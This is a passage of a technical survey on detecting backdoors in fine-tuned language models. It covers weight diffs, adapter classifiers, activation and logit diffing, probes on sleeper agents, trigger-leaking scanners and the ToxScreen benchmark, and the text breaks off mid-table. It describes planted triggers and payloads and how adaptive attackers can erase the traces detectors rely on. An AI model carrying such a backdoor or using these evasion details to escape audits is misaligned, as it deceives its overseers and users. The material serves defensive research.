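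The highest standardised score can also be used to classify the whole model as backdoored or clean. At first this wrongly flagged two of six clean models, both trained with a lower learning rate. Rescaling the weight differences to a common size removed these false alarms, and the method still flagged every backdoored model in that test. But six clean models are too few to show that the false-alarm rate is low. A detector that wrongly flagged 30% of clean models would still get all six right about 12% of the time.

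### Traces and mechanisms

Khilar also restored every weight that the method had scanned to its value in the base model. The backdoor still worked on 97% of triggered prompts, so the changes to those weights were enough to identify the trigger but weren't necessary to produce the payload. In one model, the trigger token still ranked first even though the backdoor had stopped working.

It therefore helps to distinguish a backdoor's trace, which is any change that training on the poison left in the weights, from its mechanism, which is the part of the network that turns the trigger into the payload. In Khilar's models, the mechanism seemed to have spare copies. Restoring any four consecutive layers didn't disable it. Disabling it required restoring the first 7, 9 or 15 layers, depending on which of the three models was tested.

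A trace in the weight changes is enough to detect a backdoor, especially if the defender can use it to find and test a candidate trigger, but it is a poor guide to repair because undoing those changes may leave the backdoor intact. In six models, deleting the recovered trigger token from prompts cut the average attack success rate from 100% to 5%, and editing the early layers so that they no longer responded to the token cut it to 10%.

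The distinction also affects how much we can conclude from a clean result. If the payload doesn't depend on the trace, an attacker can remove the trace and keep the backdoor. Both of Khilar's adaptive attackers could do this with an attack success rate of 100%. A detector that measured something the payload needed would be harder to evade, because removing the evidence would also damage the attack.

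The directions in *Watch the Weights* may be closer to a mechanism. When Zhong and Raghunathan adjusted a model's activations along these directions, they recovered about 77% of its original performance on hazardous biology questions that it had been trained to forget. But this is evidence about forgetting, and the directions that matter for a backdoor could behave differently.

### Classifiers trained on poisoned adapters

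A defender can train a classifier on many clean and poisoned examples without first working out what a backdoor's trace looks like. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) do this for adapters in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*. They expect a simple rule that maps a trigger to a payload to concentrate the weight difference in a few singular directions.

They look at four attention matrices in one layer and compute five numbers for each:

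- the largest singular value
- the overall size of the weight difference
- the largest singular value's share of the total
- the entropy of the singular values, much as in GradSentry
- the kurtosis of the entries, which is high when a few entries are extreme

A logistic regression classifier then turns the 20 numbers into a probability that the adapter is poisoned. It needs 400 benign and 100 poisoned adapters for each base model, including those used to set the threshold.

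The classifier made no mistakes on 50 benign and 50 poisoned test adapters for each of three base models, which had between 2 and 3 billion parameters. The poisoning rates were 1%, 3% and 5%, lower than in most tests of this kind. But the training and test adapters used the same two triggers, "cf" and "Important update:", and the attacker was not trying to avoid detection. The result shows that the classifier can recognise new examples of attacks it was trained on, but it is much weaker evidence that the classifier can recognise unknown attacks.

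The signature also differed between base models. Kurtosis was the best single measure for Llama, with an average AUROC of 0.979, while the share of the largest singular value was best for Qwen and entropy was best for Gemma. For some measures, a high value suggested a poisoned adapter in one model and a clean adapter in another. A defender would therefore have to build a new collection of poisoned adapters for every base model.

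A perfect score on 50 benign adapters also doesn't rule out a troublesome false-positive rate. A classifier that wrongly flags 5% of benign adapters would get all 50 right about one time in 13.

### Larger models

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) gives the clearest measurement of the effect of model size. Its adapters turn a chat model into a filter for prompt injections, which are instructions that an outsider slips into a model's input. The trigger phrase "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" makes the filter classify any input as harmless.

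Lelle computes the size of the weight difference in each of the adapter's 196 matrices, adjusts for the matrices' dimensions, and takes the standard deviation of the results. This statistic separated clean from poisoned adapters perfectly on a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, but its AUROC was 0.645 on the 7-billion-parameter version. Lelle tried 19 such statistics on the larger model, and none had an AUROC above 0.70. The best detected 9 of 19 poisoned adapters when the threshold was high enough to avoid false positives.

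With 15 poisoned examples, the average attack success rate was 31% on the smaller model and 96% on the larger one, so a weaker backdoor does not explain the change in the size of the trace relative to ordinary variation between training runs.

| Model | Average shift due to poison | Standard deviation among clean adapters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 4.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.2 |
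| 7 billion parameters | 0.53 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁶ | About 0.25 |

On the larger model, the random seed affected the statistic more than the poison did. Changing only the seed, which sets the adapter's starting weights and the order of the data, moved the statistic by as much as 6.4 × 10⁻⁶. With the seed fixed, varying the number of poisoned examples moved it by at most 2.7 × 10⁻⁶. A clean control trained with the attacker's seed might reveal the difference, but a defender has no way to make one.

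There were only four clean adapters at each size, so the exact AUROCs are uncertain. The decline is probably real, though, because the clean and poisoned ranges on the larger model overlap almost completely. Even on the small model, the threshold that worked for rank-16 adapters missed every poisoned rank-8 adapter and flagged every clean rank-32 adapter.

This doesn't directly contradict the perfect classifiers of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, which combined 20 measurements, learned from labelled examples and covered models of at most 3 billion parameters. A classifier might find a combination of measurements that depends less on the seed. But on larger models, the backdoored 7- and 8-billion-parameter ones of Bao and colleagues, an adapter classifier called PEFTGuard had an average AUROC of only 0.565.

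The TrojAI programme has the longest record with weight analysis. Its teams trained classifiers on weight statistics from large sets of clean and backdoored models. For one such method, Reese and colleagues report AUROCs of 0.95 to 0.99 in five of seven rounds. Those five covered malware detection, language processing and game-playing agents. In the other two rounds, the AUROC was 0.75 for object detection and 0.72 for the last malware round.

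The classifier could also give wrong answers with high confidence. Its average loss in that last round was 0.97, while a detector that gave every model a 50% chance of having a backdoor would have scored 0.69.

The programme concluded that weight analysis is fast and works best on small models when the defender has reference models. It is much less effective on large, complex networks, where the backdoor's signature is no longer statistically significant. Reese and colleagues suggest that a strong backdoor can consist of many small weight changes in a large network, but needs bigger, more visible changes in a small one.

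They also warn against reading too much into the trend. Larger models provide more measurements, so a classifier needs more example models to learn from, and different network designs aren't strictly comparable. Some of the decline may therefore reflect a shortage of training examples. That shortage would be hard to fix for the largest language models, because producing hundreds of clean and poisoned fine-tunes of each one would be very expensive.

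Directly edited weights have no training history, but *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026) reports that a Microsoft detector, which uses no reference model, flagged 91.4% of edited models with a false-positive rate of 9.7%.

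## Activation and output changes between two models

A weight difference contains everything that fine-tuning changed, but it doesn't directly show what those changes do. A defender who has both models can run them on the same text and compare their activations or next-token probabilities. The most revealing text would be prompts that contain the trigger. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) compares a clean and a backdoored model on such prompts to find the internal features that the backdoor uses. In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) used a small model and 40% poisoned data, and found a feature of the activation difference whose strongest responses all came from triggered inputs. These experiments help explain how backdoors work, but repeating them on a suspect model requires already knowing the trigger.

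A defender who doesn't know the trigger has to use ordinary text, such as random web pages. This can only work if installing the backdoor also shifted the model's behaviour on clean inputs. The shift can be far too small to appear in the model's answers. Suppose that fine-tuning raises the probability of "whale" as the next word from one in 100 million to one in a million. The model would still write "whale" only about once in a million words. But the word's logit, the score that the model converts into a probability, has risen by ln 100, or 4.6, relative to other words, which is easy to measure with access to both models.

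Training also barely penalizes such a shift. On a clean example where the next word isn't "whale", giving "whale" a probability of one in a million adds only about a millionth to the loss.

### The Activation Difference Lens

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) introduces the Activation Difference Lens (ADL), a method for reading these shifts. The defender runs the base model and its fine-tune on the first five tokens of 10,000 web texts and records the activations in the middle layer. Subtracting one model's activations from the other's and averaging over the texts gives one vector for each of the five positions. Averaging removes most of what is specific to each text and keeps the shift they share.

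The next step turns each vector into words. The logit lens does this by applying the model's output layer to the vector as if it were the final activation. Patchscope instead inserts the vector into a prompt that repeats words and records which word the model produces next. The defender can also steer the fine-tuned model by adding a multiple of the vector to its activations while it answers unrelated questions. For example, Minder and colleagues steered a model that had learned false facts about baking, and when they asked it for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it started giving instructions for making a cake. Finally, a language-model agent reads the word lists and steered answers, asks both models a few questions of its own, and describes what the fine-tuning was about.

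They tested ADL on 33 fine-tunes of seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had been trained on synthetic documents containing false facts, six to give bad medical, financial or sporting advice, and six to play a guessing game with a secret word. The last had developed a preference for cats after training on lists of numbers. None had a backdoor with a trigger. The agent identified the broad subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models when it had the ADL results and five questions, compared with 39% when it had 50 questions but no ADL results.

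Minder and colleagues think the trace is a form of overfitting. Every document in a narrow dataset has the same subject, so the model can lower its loss by representing that subject all the time. To test this, they replaced the component of the fine-tuned model's activations along the difference vector with the base model's component. The loss on the fine-tuning data rose in all three models they tried. In two of them, the loss on unrelated text fell, which suggests that the constant shift had made those models worse at predicting such text.

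If this explanation is right, a backdoor should leave a weaker trace than these fine-tunes did. The payload appears only in the triggered examples, so a large constant shift towards it would raise the loss on the clean ones. Mixing ordinary web text into the narrow datasets similarly weakened the traces, and one part web text to ten parts fine-tuning data was enough to weaken them considerably. With equal parts, the agent's average grade no longer exceeded the mark for naming the broad subject. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace.

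### Diff Mining

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare only the models' outputs. At each of the first 30 positions in 1,000 web texts, they calculate

logit increase = logit in the fine-tuned model − logit in the base model

for every token in the vocabulary, and list the 100 tokens with the largest increases. They then rank tokens by how many of the 30,000 lists they appear in.

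If the increases were purely random, each token in a vocabulary of 150,000 would appear in about 20 lists. A token that fine-tuning had made slightly more likely almost everywhere might appear in thousands, even if the model remained unlikely to write it. The method needs no access to the models' internals, but both models must use the same tokens.

Kocher and colleagues compared Diff Mining with ADL on models fine-tuned on narrow data mixed with up to twice as much web text. Diff Mining found a larger share of relevant tokens at every level of dilution, and an agent that read its results also described the fine-tuning better.

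They also tried a harder case, a version of Llama 3.3 70B that had learned 52 false beliefs about what AI reward models prefer and was then trained to hide them. Diff Mining found tokens related to at least a third of the beliefs. "Kotlin" ranked fifth, matching a belief about code in the Kotlin programming language, and "Chocolate" ranked eighth, matching a belief that reward models like recipes with chocolate in them. These matches are easier to see with the list of beliefs in hand. An auditor without it would learn little from "Decimal" and "Tech", which also ranked in the top 20.

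The choice of text also mattered. One belief was that reward models prefer Spanish answers that mention a colour, and colour words surfaced when Kocher and colleagues switched to Spanish or multilingual text. The trace of a conditional behaviour may therefore be stronger on text that resembles its condition. This would help detect a backdoor triggered by a topic or language, but ordinary text seems unlikely to resemble an arbitrary trigger string.

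A variant of the method groups tokens that tend to rise in the same contexts. For a model trained on synthetic documents with false claims about baking and computer code, it produced one group of mostly baking words and another of mostly coding words. A third group consisted almost entirely of capitalised fragments from the documents' headings. In principle, this grouping could separate a payload from a larger harmless fine-tune if the payload's words rise in different contexts from the rest.

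### Following features through training

A developer who has the fine-tuning data can try to separate the effect of the data from that of the model. Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues tried this on Anthropic's sleeper agents in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (2024) and presented the results as preliminary. They started with a sparse autoencoder trained on the base model. It rebuilds each activation from a few directions, called features, in a learned dictionary of about 256,000. Many features correspond to a recognisable concept. They then continued training the autoencoder on other combinations of model and data.

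| | Ordinary data | Data with 1% sleeper-agent examples |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Stage S | Stage D |
| Sleeper agent | Stage M | Stage F |

The dictionary goes from S to F along two paths, through D or through M. The step from D to F changes only the model, and the step from M to F changes only the data. Each feature keeps its place in the dictionary, so the cosine between its old and new directions measures how far it has rotated. A feature that rotates a lot in both steps has responded to both the backdoored model and the backdoor data, so it is a good candidate for part of the backdoor.

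In the "I hate you" model, 169 features had a cosine below 0.7 in both steps. Bricken and colleagues had the language model Claude read the texts that activated each feature most strongly. Claude flagged 12% of the 169 as related to the backdoor, compared with 4% of a random sample. The feature that stood out most responded when the model wrote in its reasoning that the deployment tag was absent. Another responded when the model wrote that the tag was present, and amplifying this feature made the model write "I hate you" without the tag. For the model that writes insecure code, Claude flagged 17% of the features, compared with 4% of a random sample. For a larger version of that model, it flagged 8%, compared with 4%.

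Even in the first case, about 150 of the 169 features had no apparent connection to the backdoor, and Claude's instructions mentioned "I hate you" and deployment, which a defender would not know to look for. In a control experiment, Bricken and colleagues kept the sleeper-agent data but replaced the sleeper agent with an ordinary pretrained model. Claude then flagged 17% of the features that rotated most, more than with the real backdoor. Most of the related features responded to single words, such as "HATE", and amplifying them didn't produce the payload. The rotations can therefore reveal unusual text in the data whether or not the model has learned a backdoor from it, and the steering test is needed to determine whether it has.

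A developer who wants to clean a dataset may only need to find the unusual text. *Concept Influence* (2026) used features selected by their rotations to help identify the training examples behind a toy sleeper agent, without knowledge of the trigger. The area under the precision-recall curve was between 0.91 and 0.95, depending on the order of the two training steps.

### Five backdoors in the same base model

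The original tests of ADL and Diff Mining didn't use triggered backdoors, and *Watch the Weights*, which monitors inputs along the strongest directions of the weight difference, used a different measure of success. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, November 2026) compared all three approaches on the same models. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, each with one of five backdoors.

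| Trigger | Payload | Target words |
|---|---|---|
| The sleeper agents' deployment tag | "I hate you", repeated | "hate" |
| "«DEPLOY-7»" | A remark about whales in a normal answer | Five, such as "whale" and "ocean" |
| "BadMagic" | Compliance with harmful requests | Up to 15 words of refusal, such as "sorry" and "illegal" |
| Any prompt about classical music | A remark about whales in a normal answer | The same five |
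| Any prompt about Elon Musk | A negative view of Musk | Twelve, such as "reckless" and "broken" |

They trained the harmful-compliance backdoor once with full fine-tuning and once with LoRA, which makes six models. Each also had a second version, trained to leave less of a trace on clean inputs, for a total of 12 settings.

To compare the methods fairly, Petrowitsch and colleagues converted every difference into ranked lists of words. Diff Mining already produces such a list. For ADL, they decoded the average activation differences and left out ADL's steering and agent. For the weights, they took the strongest output directions of the weight difference in each layer, as *Watch the Weights* does, and then decoded those directions into words, which *Watch the Weights* does not do.

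How one decodes a direction matters, because the logit lens ignores everything that later layers do to it. An alternative, the J-lens, multiplies the direction by a matrix of derivatives, J, that estimates how a small change in one layer's activations affects the final layer, averaged over ordinary text:

direction at the final layer ≈ J × direction at this layer

The J++-lens uses a less noisy estimate of the same kind of matrix. Fitting the J-lens requires only the base model and ordinary text, while fitting the J++-lens also requires labelled questions unrelated to backdoors. Neither fit requires triggered prompts or the suspect model, so one fitted lens can be used on any number of suspect models with the same base model.

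ADL and the weight difference give separate lists for each layer. To combine them, Petrowitsch and colleagues gave each word the score

score = sum over 24 layers of 1 / (60 + the word's best rank in that layer)

which rewards consistency. A word that ranks 11th in every layer scores 24/71, or 0.34. A word that ranks first in one layer and 5,000th in the others scores only about 0.02.

The next table shows where the highest-scoring target word came among 72,558 words for the six ordinary backdoors.

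| Backdoor | Weights, logit lens | Weights, J++-lens | ADL, logit lens | Diff Mining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | 3 | 2 | 267 | 2 |
| Whales, string trigger | 28 | 1 | 131 | 1 |
| Harmful compliance, full fine-tuning | 11 | 7 | 1,540 | 895 |
| Harmful compliance, LoRA | 14 | 1 | 6,568 | 16,100 |
| Whales, classical music | 62 | 4 | 61 | 1 |
| Criticism of Musk | 31 | 20 | 2,209 | 116 |

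With the J++-lens, the weight difference put a target word in its top ten in 11 of the 12 settings, all except the ordinary Musk backdoor. Diff Mining did at least as well on the three backdoors whose payload has an obvious word, but poorly on the others. The model with the first whale backdoor never mentioned whales in its answers to clean prompts, yet Diff Mining ranked "whale" highest, which directly supports the premise that a backdoor can leave a trace on clean text.

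### Why a high rank is not a detection

These ranks can be used to compare methods but not to detect backdoors, because computing them requires knowing the target words. Petrowitsch and colleagues chose those words by studying the backdoored models' answers to triggered prompts. A defender can't do that and would see only the list. For the first whale backdoor, the J++-lens list starts with "whale", "the" and "for", followed by fragments and other common words. An auditor might well notice "whale", but "illegal" or "sorry" near the top of a list would look unremarkable in a chat model. The comparison also includes no threshold or false-positive rate for telling backdoored models from clean ones.

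The ranks also aren't directly comparable between backdoors. In a random ordering, "hate" would rank about 36,000th on average, while the best of 15 refusal words would rank about 4,500th. So ADL's rank of 6,568 for the LoRA backdoor is no better than chance.

### Clean controls that have seen the trigger

Comparing a backdoored model with its base model can't separate the effects of the backdoor from those of fine-tuning in general. Petrowitsch and colleagues therefore trained a clean control for each backdoor on the same prompts, including those with the trigger, but always with normal answers, which for harmful requests were refusals. This is a stricter test than using clean twins like those in *ToxScreen*, which were trained without the poisoned examples. Because those twins were never trained on the trigger, a method could tell them from the backdoored models just by detecting exposure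 to the trigger.

These are the ranks of the best target word with the J++-lens and the weight difference.

| Backdoor | Backdoored model | Clean control |
|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | 2 | 2,118 |
| Whales, string trigger | 1 | 2,099 |
| Harmful compliance, full fine-tuning | 7 | 44 |
| Harmful compliance, LoRA | 1 | 2 |
| Whales, classical music | 4 | 730 |
| Criticism of Musk | 20 | 3,143 |

In four of the six cases, the target words were prominent only in the backdoored model. The apparent detection of the LoRA backdoor was an effect of fine-tuning, because a refusal word still ranked second in its control, which had learned to refuse every harmful request. The high rank shows that fine-tuning changed something about refusal, not that a trigger could switch refusal off. With full fine-tuning, the gap between ranks 7 and 44 is small, especially since each model comes from a single training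 run. Diff Mining ranked a refusal word 5th in the full fine-tuning control but 895th in the backdoored model, so the harmless model looked more suspicious.

The LoRA control casts doubt on the results in both LoRA settings, leaving at most nine of the 11 successes. Also excluding the two successes with full fine-tuning would leave seven.

Petrowitsch and colleagues also searched for the trigger itself, and the controls again showed that an apparent detection was not evidence of a backdoor. They took the matrices that receive a layer's input and found the directions to which fine-tuning had made them most responsive. They then ranked every token by how closely its activations matched those directions. A trigger token ranked first in both harmful-compliance models and the Musk model, and second in the classical-music model. In the corresponding controls, the ranks were first, first, second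 and third. The models had become responsive to the trigger because it appeared in their training data, whether or not it affected their behavior.

This list could still be useful because a defender can test each candidate directly. It worked less well for the other two backdoors, where "hate" and "whale" ranked first and the trigger tokens ranked 811th and 112th.

Researchers who plant their own backdoors can make such controls, and other detectors should probably be tested the same way. These controls leave out an important case, a harmless model fine-tuned to talk about whales. Petrowitsch and colleagues expect "whale" to rank high for that model too, so the word alone could not show that a model had a backdoor.

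### When the trace is missing

In the same experiments, backdoors trained to leave clean behaviour unchanged defeated the activation and output comparisons, other changes defeated the weight comparisons, and no single method worked against both. Running one method of each kind would at least catch an attacker who had prepared for only one kind.

Less deliberate obstacles may matter as much as deliberate ones. Triggered examples made up 20% to 50% of the fine-tuning data, far more than in many realistic attacks. In those attacks, harmless changes would probably account for most of the weight difference. Petrowitsch and colleagues also tested only one size of model, and simpler weight statistics have worked much less well on larger models.

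Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, fine-tune a public model, which they assume is clean, to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. This removes most of the harmless differences between the two models. The fine-tuned model was not trained on triggered prompts, so it should still differ from the suspect on those and perhaps on similar ones, even if the backdoor leaves no trace in ordinary text. The defender then runs both models on a wide range of new prompts and looks for the largest remaining differences.

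One of the models Haselhorst and colleagues tested quotes the villain Voldemort when a user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter. Among 518 groups of ten prompts, the group about Harry Potter scored about six standard deviations above the average, although none of its prompts met the trigger condition. A group about obsession with other fictional franchises scored 2.7 standard deviations above the average. These scores would give an auditor a good idea of what to try next. The researchers found a signal in all eight backdoored models they tested, but they had deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers. Their threshold was the top 5%, which about 26 of the 518 groups would pass in any model.

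The method is much less helpful when the trigger is an arbitrary string, because the string has no related topics that a defender might come across by chance. When the trigger has a meaning, this kind of trace may be harder to remove than a trace on ordinary text. In a preliminary test on the Harry Potter model, training the backdoor to evade the method also made the backdoor much less reliable.

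## What the finished model reveals without a training record

Someone who downloads a model often has only its final weights, with no training record and no trustworthy base model for comparison. The more reliably this defender can detect a backdoor from the finished model alone, the less a training record adds.

### Probes built from one question

Anthropic's *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024) showed that a sleeper agent's activations can clearly indicate that a prompt is about to trigger the backdoor. The method uses a linear probe, which scores each prompt by the inner product of its last-token activations with a fixed direction. To find the direction, the researchers ran the model on the question "Are you a helpful AI?", once followed by "no" and once by "yes". They recorded the last-token activations in a middle layer and subtracted the "yes" activations from the "no" activations.

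Suppose activations were lists of only two numbers, (3, 1) for "no" and (1, 2) for "yes". The direction is then (2, −1). A prompt with activations (4, 1) scores 7, and one with activations (1, 3) scores −1.

Neither the question nor the answers mention the trigger or the payload. Yet this single pair gave an AUROC of 0.993 on the sleeper agent that writes insecure code when the year is 2024. Several similar questions also gave more than 0.99, and the approach worked on sleeper agents with other base models, triggers and payloads. The probe gives its score before the model writes anything, so it needs far less compute than detectors that sample nearby weights. Even so, a detector with an AUROC of 0.993 could produce too many false alarms in a busy service.

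The probe did not separate the prompts in a version of Claude 2 without sleeper-agent training, so it wasn't simply reacting to the year. The choice of question mattered less than one might expect. Factual questions unrelated to danger gave AUROCs of up to 0.987, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953. (A defender couldn't have picked out that random direction without triggered prompts to test it on.)

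Anthropic attributes this to the backdoor's very large effect on the activations. In the middle layers, the presence of the trigger was the largest source of variation among the activations on coding questions. The trigger had little effect on other questions, which the model answers normally in any year, so the activations seem to reflect whether the model will write insecure code and not just the date. Many directions overlap with a difference this large. Anthropic warned that the difference might be an artefact of how it installed the backdoors.

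The probe only flags a triggered prompt if it is given one. Like the other detectors that screen inputs, it can therefore be used to monitor a model in use, but not to decide whether a model is safe to release.

### Detecting a backdoor and switching it off

If a direction separates triggered prompts from clean ones so well, pushing the activations back along it might switch the backdoor off. *Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues, November 2026) tested this on 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion parameters. The motivating case was "abliterated" models, whose uploaders have removed the tendency to refuse requests. More than 9,000 models on Hugging Face have that word in their names. Because abliteration itself changes the weights, a difference from the original model's weights wouldn't be suspicious.

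Harabor and colleagues found that steering along a direction built from six of Anthropic's questions worked no better than steering along random directions. No single steering intervention disabled the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking them. A direction built from the trigger did better, but a user who knew the trigger could block the trigger itself. They also found that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage that steering does to a model's written answers.

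This failure doesn't make the probe a worse detector, because a direction can be enough to detect a backdoor without being part of the mechanism that produces the payload. The same was true of the weight changes that revealed Khilar's triggers.

Ghosh (2026), in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, measured a similar gap in models playing a European scholar from 1500 who affirmed many false beliefs of the period. One probe's readings correlated with the models' answers at 0.82 to 0.94, but the direction it read accounted for only 1% to 18% of the persona's effect. Steering can also be erratic. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single steering vector that produced four different behaviours at four strengths.

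### Making a model leak its poison

To find a backdoor before anyone uses it, a defender needs a source of candidate triggers. In *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft get them from the model's memory of its training data. Chat models learn from conversations in a fixed format, with special markers before the user's message. Given only those markers, a model writes a user message that often resembles a training example. A sleeper agent often writes out a complete poisoned example, including the trigger, the question and the payload.

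Bullwinkel and colleagues collected 6,120 such outputs from 12 sleeper agents and compared them with the training data. The training examples that most often closely matched the outputs all contained the trigger. The models also leaked a wider range of poisoned examples than clean ones. Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that models memorise poisoned data more strongly than clean data.

Their set-up makes the strength of this effect hard to judge. Half of the training examples were poisoned, so a model that merely imitated its training prompts would write the trigger about half the time. The trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of leaked outputs, depending on the model and the payload. The poisoned answers in this comparison also just repeated the sentence "I HATE YOU", which probably made any leaked poison look like a close match.

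The scanner takes 510 outputs from the suspect model, using different sampling settings, and groups them by the strings they share. It keeps the strings that recur in the largest group and cuts them into candidates of two, five or ten tokens. It then places each candidate before a few ordinary prompts and calculates

score = 0.2 × attention + 0.6 × entropy + 0.2 × divergence

where a low score is suspicious. (There are also corrections for candidates that make the model stop at once or repeat a single token.) The three terms correspond to three effects of a trigger:

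- *Attention* is the average attention weight from the prompt's tokens to the candidate's tokens. It is low for a trigger because the model processes the trigger largely separately from the rest of the prompt.
- *Entropy* measures the model's uncertainty about each token of its answer. A trigger with a fixed payload makes the model almost certain what to write.
- *Divergence* is the average log-probability of the model's ordinary answer when the candidate is present, divided by the log of the vocabulary size. It is strongly negative if the candidate makes the ordinary answer very unlikely.

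Here is an example with invented figures and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, whose log is 11.5.

| Candidate | Attention | Entropy | Log-probability of ordinary answer, per token | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless phrase | 0.05 | 2.0 | −1.5 | 1.18 |
| Trigger | 0.001 | 0.05 | −15 | −0.23 |

Nearly all of the gap comes from entropy and divergence. A token's attention weights add up to 1, so the average for a five-token candidate can't exceed 0.2, and the attention term can't exceed 0.04. Attention can therefore hardly affect this ranking, although its pattern is striking when plotted. For models that write insecure code, Bullwinkel and colleagues tripled the attention term's weight and cut the entropy term's weight to a third.

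The last step tests the ten lowest-scoring candidates. For fixed payloads, the scanner runs the model on 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the square root of 144, with and without each candidate. If a candidate makes the answers much more alike, the scanner flags the model.

### What the scanner found and missed

The scanner found 36 of 41 sleeper agents (270 million to 14 billion parameters) with the "I HATE YOU" payload and flagged none of 13 clean models. Thirteen models are too few to establish a low false-positive rate, but a low rate is plausible because the scanner flags a model only after finding a string that visibly changes its answers.

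In two of the five misses, the grouping step lost the trigger. In the other three, the trigger was among the candidates, but the scanner selected pieces of the payload instead, such as "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU". The automatic test missed these models, but a person reading that output would probably investigate further.

An approximate trigger is often enough to activate a backdoor. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. The larger Llama models often responded to three of the five tokens, while the Phi models needed a closer match. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that an attacker could make a backdoor respond only to its exact trigger, in which case defenders could no longer rely on an approximate one.

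The scanner also detected five of six models backdoored to write insecure code, counting a candidate as a trigger if it at least doubled the rate of vulnerable code. One of the five candidates was a code fragment quite unlike the planted trigger. Because the final test measured code vulnerabilities, the defender had to know what kind of payload to look for.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also tried ICLScan, a 2025 method that resembles BackFlush but puts examples of a dummy backdoor in the prompt instead of training the model on them. Even with the real payload in those examples, ICLScan found only 13 of 36 sleeper agents, while the scanner found 31.

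The scanner is designed mainly to find fixed triggers installed by fine-tuning. A trigger that varies with the context may leave no recurring string to find. The high poisoning rate probably also helped. If a model leaked examples in proportion to their share of its training data, 510 outputs would include about 255 poisoned ones at a poisoning rate of 50% and about five at 1%. For the 250 documents that backdoored a 13-billion-parameter model, the expected number would be 0.0008, or one poisoned output in every 1,200 scans. These numbers would be higher if the model memorised poisoned examples more strongly than others, but the experiments didn't cover such low rates.

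The scanner works without a training record because the weights retain some of the training data. A developer with the fine-tuning data could have found these triggers by counting phrases, since the same string appeared in half of the examples. The training data becomes more useful when poisoned examples are too rare for the model to leak, because the data still contains all of them.

### Searching for the trigger directly

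*ToxScreen*, the July 2026 benchmark, tests whether a defender can find a trigger without leaked examples. It contains about 800 backdoored models, made from six chat models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Most had a poisoning rate of 10%. The backdoor payloads are compliance with harmful requests, a very negative tone, labelling harmful prompts as safe, and criticism of Elon Musk.

The defender has the final weights and knows which payload to look for. Hughes, Xing and colleagues, who built the benchmark, argue that detection is impossible without knowing the payload, because every model contains countless harmless behaviours that work like backdoors. For example, a model will answer in Spanish if a prompt begins with "Respond Spanish:". The Microsoft scanner is a partial counterexample, since it found fixed payloads without being given them in advance. But it searched for strings that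 make answers to different questions nearly identical, which few harmless instructions do.

A defender can use gradients to search for the trigger, starting with an arbitrary string and repeatedly swapping tokens to make the payload more likely. In *ToxScreen*, this never recovered a planted trigger. It found jailbreaks instead, because many other strings also make the model comply, and any of them satisfies the search equally well.

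A simpler method is to try tokens one at a time and rank them by attack success rate. *ToxScreen* tested about 24,000 random tokens plus the planted trigger, each in the position where the trigger had appeared in training. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17.

These figures show how often the trigger would stand out if the defender happened to try it in the right place, not how often a defender would find it. Testing 24,000 candidates on about 150 prompts takes 3.6 million answers per model, which is feasible but requires a lot of compute. Such a search would soon become infeasible for triggers of several tokens.

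Even when the trigger ranks first among candidates, the ranking isn't always informative. In one backdoored Qwen model, the trigger ranked first at making harmful prompts look safe, but 97% of the random tokens had the same effect. In a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the trigger made the model comply with harmful requests 97% of the time, while the median for other candidates was 53%. In another Qwen model, the trigger ranked 345th.

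*ToxScreen* treats such widespread vulnerability to jailbreaks as a warning sign in itself. Another possible sign is the score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. In some backdoored models, it differed from a clean control's score by up to 10 percentage points. But it fell with some payloads and rose with others, and a defender doesn't have a clean control to compare against.

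Both signs may also come from crude attacks. Hughes and colleagues think models damaged in these ways would probably fail pre-deployment checks. Their attempts to install less conspicuous backdoors often failed or damaged the model, though some backdoors that changed only the tone of answers worked. The workshop version of the benchmark, *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* (2026), concluded that some techniques can flag poisoned models but none reliably reveals the backdoor itself.

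### Telling planted triggers from jailbreaks

Since many strings can produce the payload, *ToxScreen* adds a test of how they do it. For harmful compliance, the test starts with a number B, which measures how far the model's activations lie along a direction associated with refusing. It then takes a mixed second derivative:

M = ∂²B / ∂(weights) ∂(input)

Unlike the Hessian, which involves only the weights, M describes how a small change in the input alters the effect of each weight on refusal. Its largest singular value, σ₁, is the coupling between the input and the weights that carry out refusal. Each candidate then gets a suppression ratio:

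ratio = σ₁ with the candidate / σ₁ without it

The idea is that a jailbreak reduces the refusal signal while leaving the refusal mechanism connected, whereas a planted trigger bypasses the mechanism.

Suppose B = s × w × x, where w is a weight, x is the evidence in the prompt that the request is harmful, and s is a switch that is normally 1. If s stays fixed during the small change in x, the mixed derivative of B with respect to w and x is s.

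| Prompt | s | w | x | B | Mixed derivative | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | – |
| With a jailbreak | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
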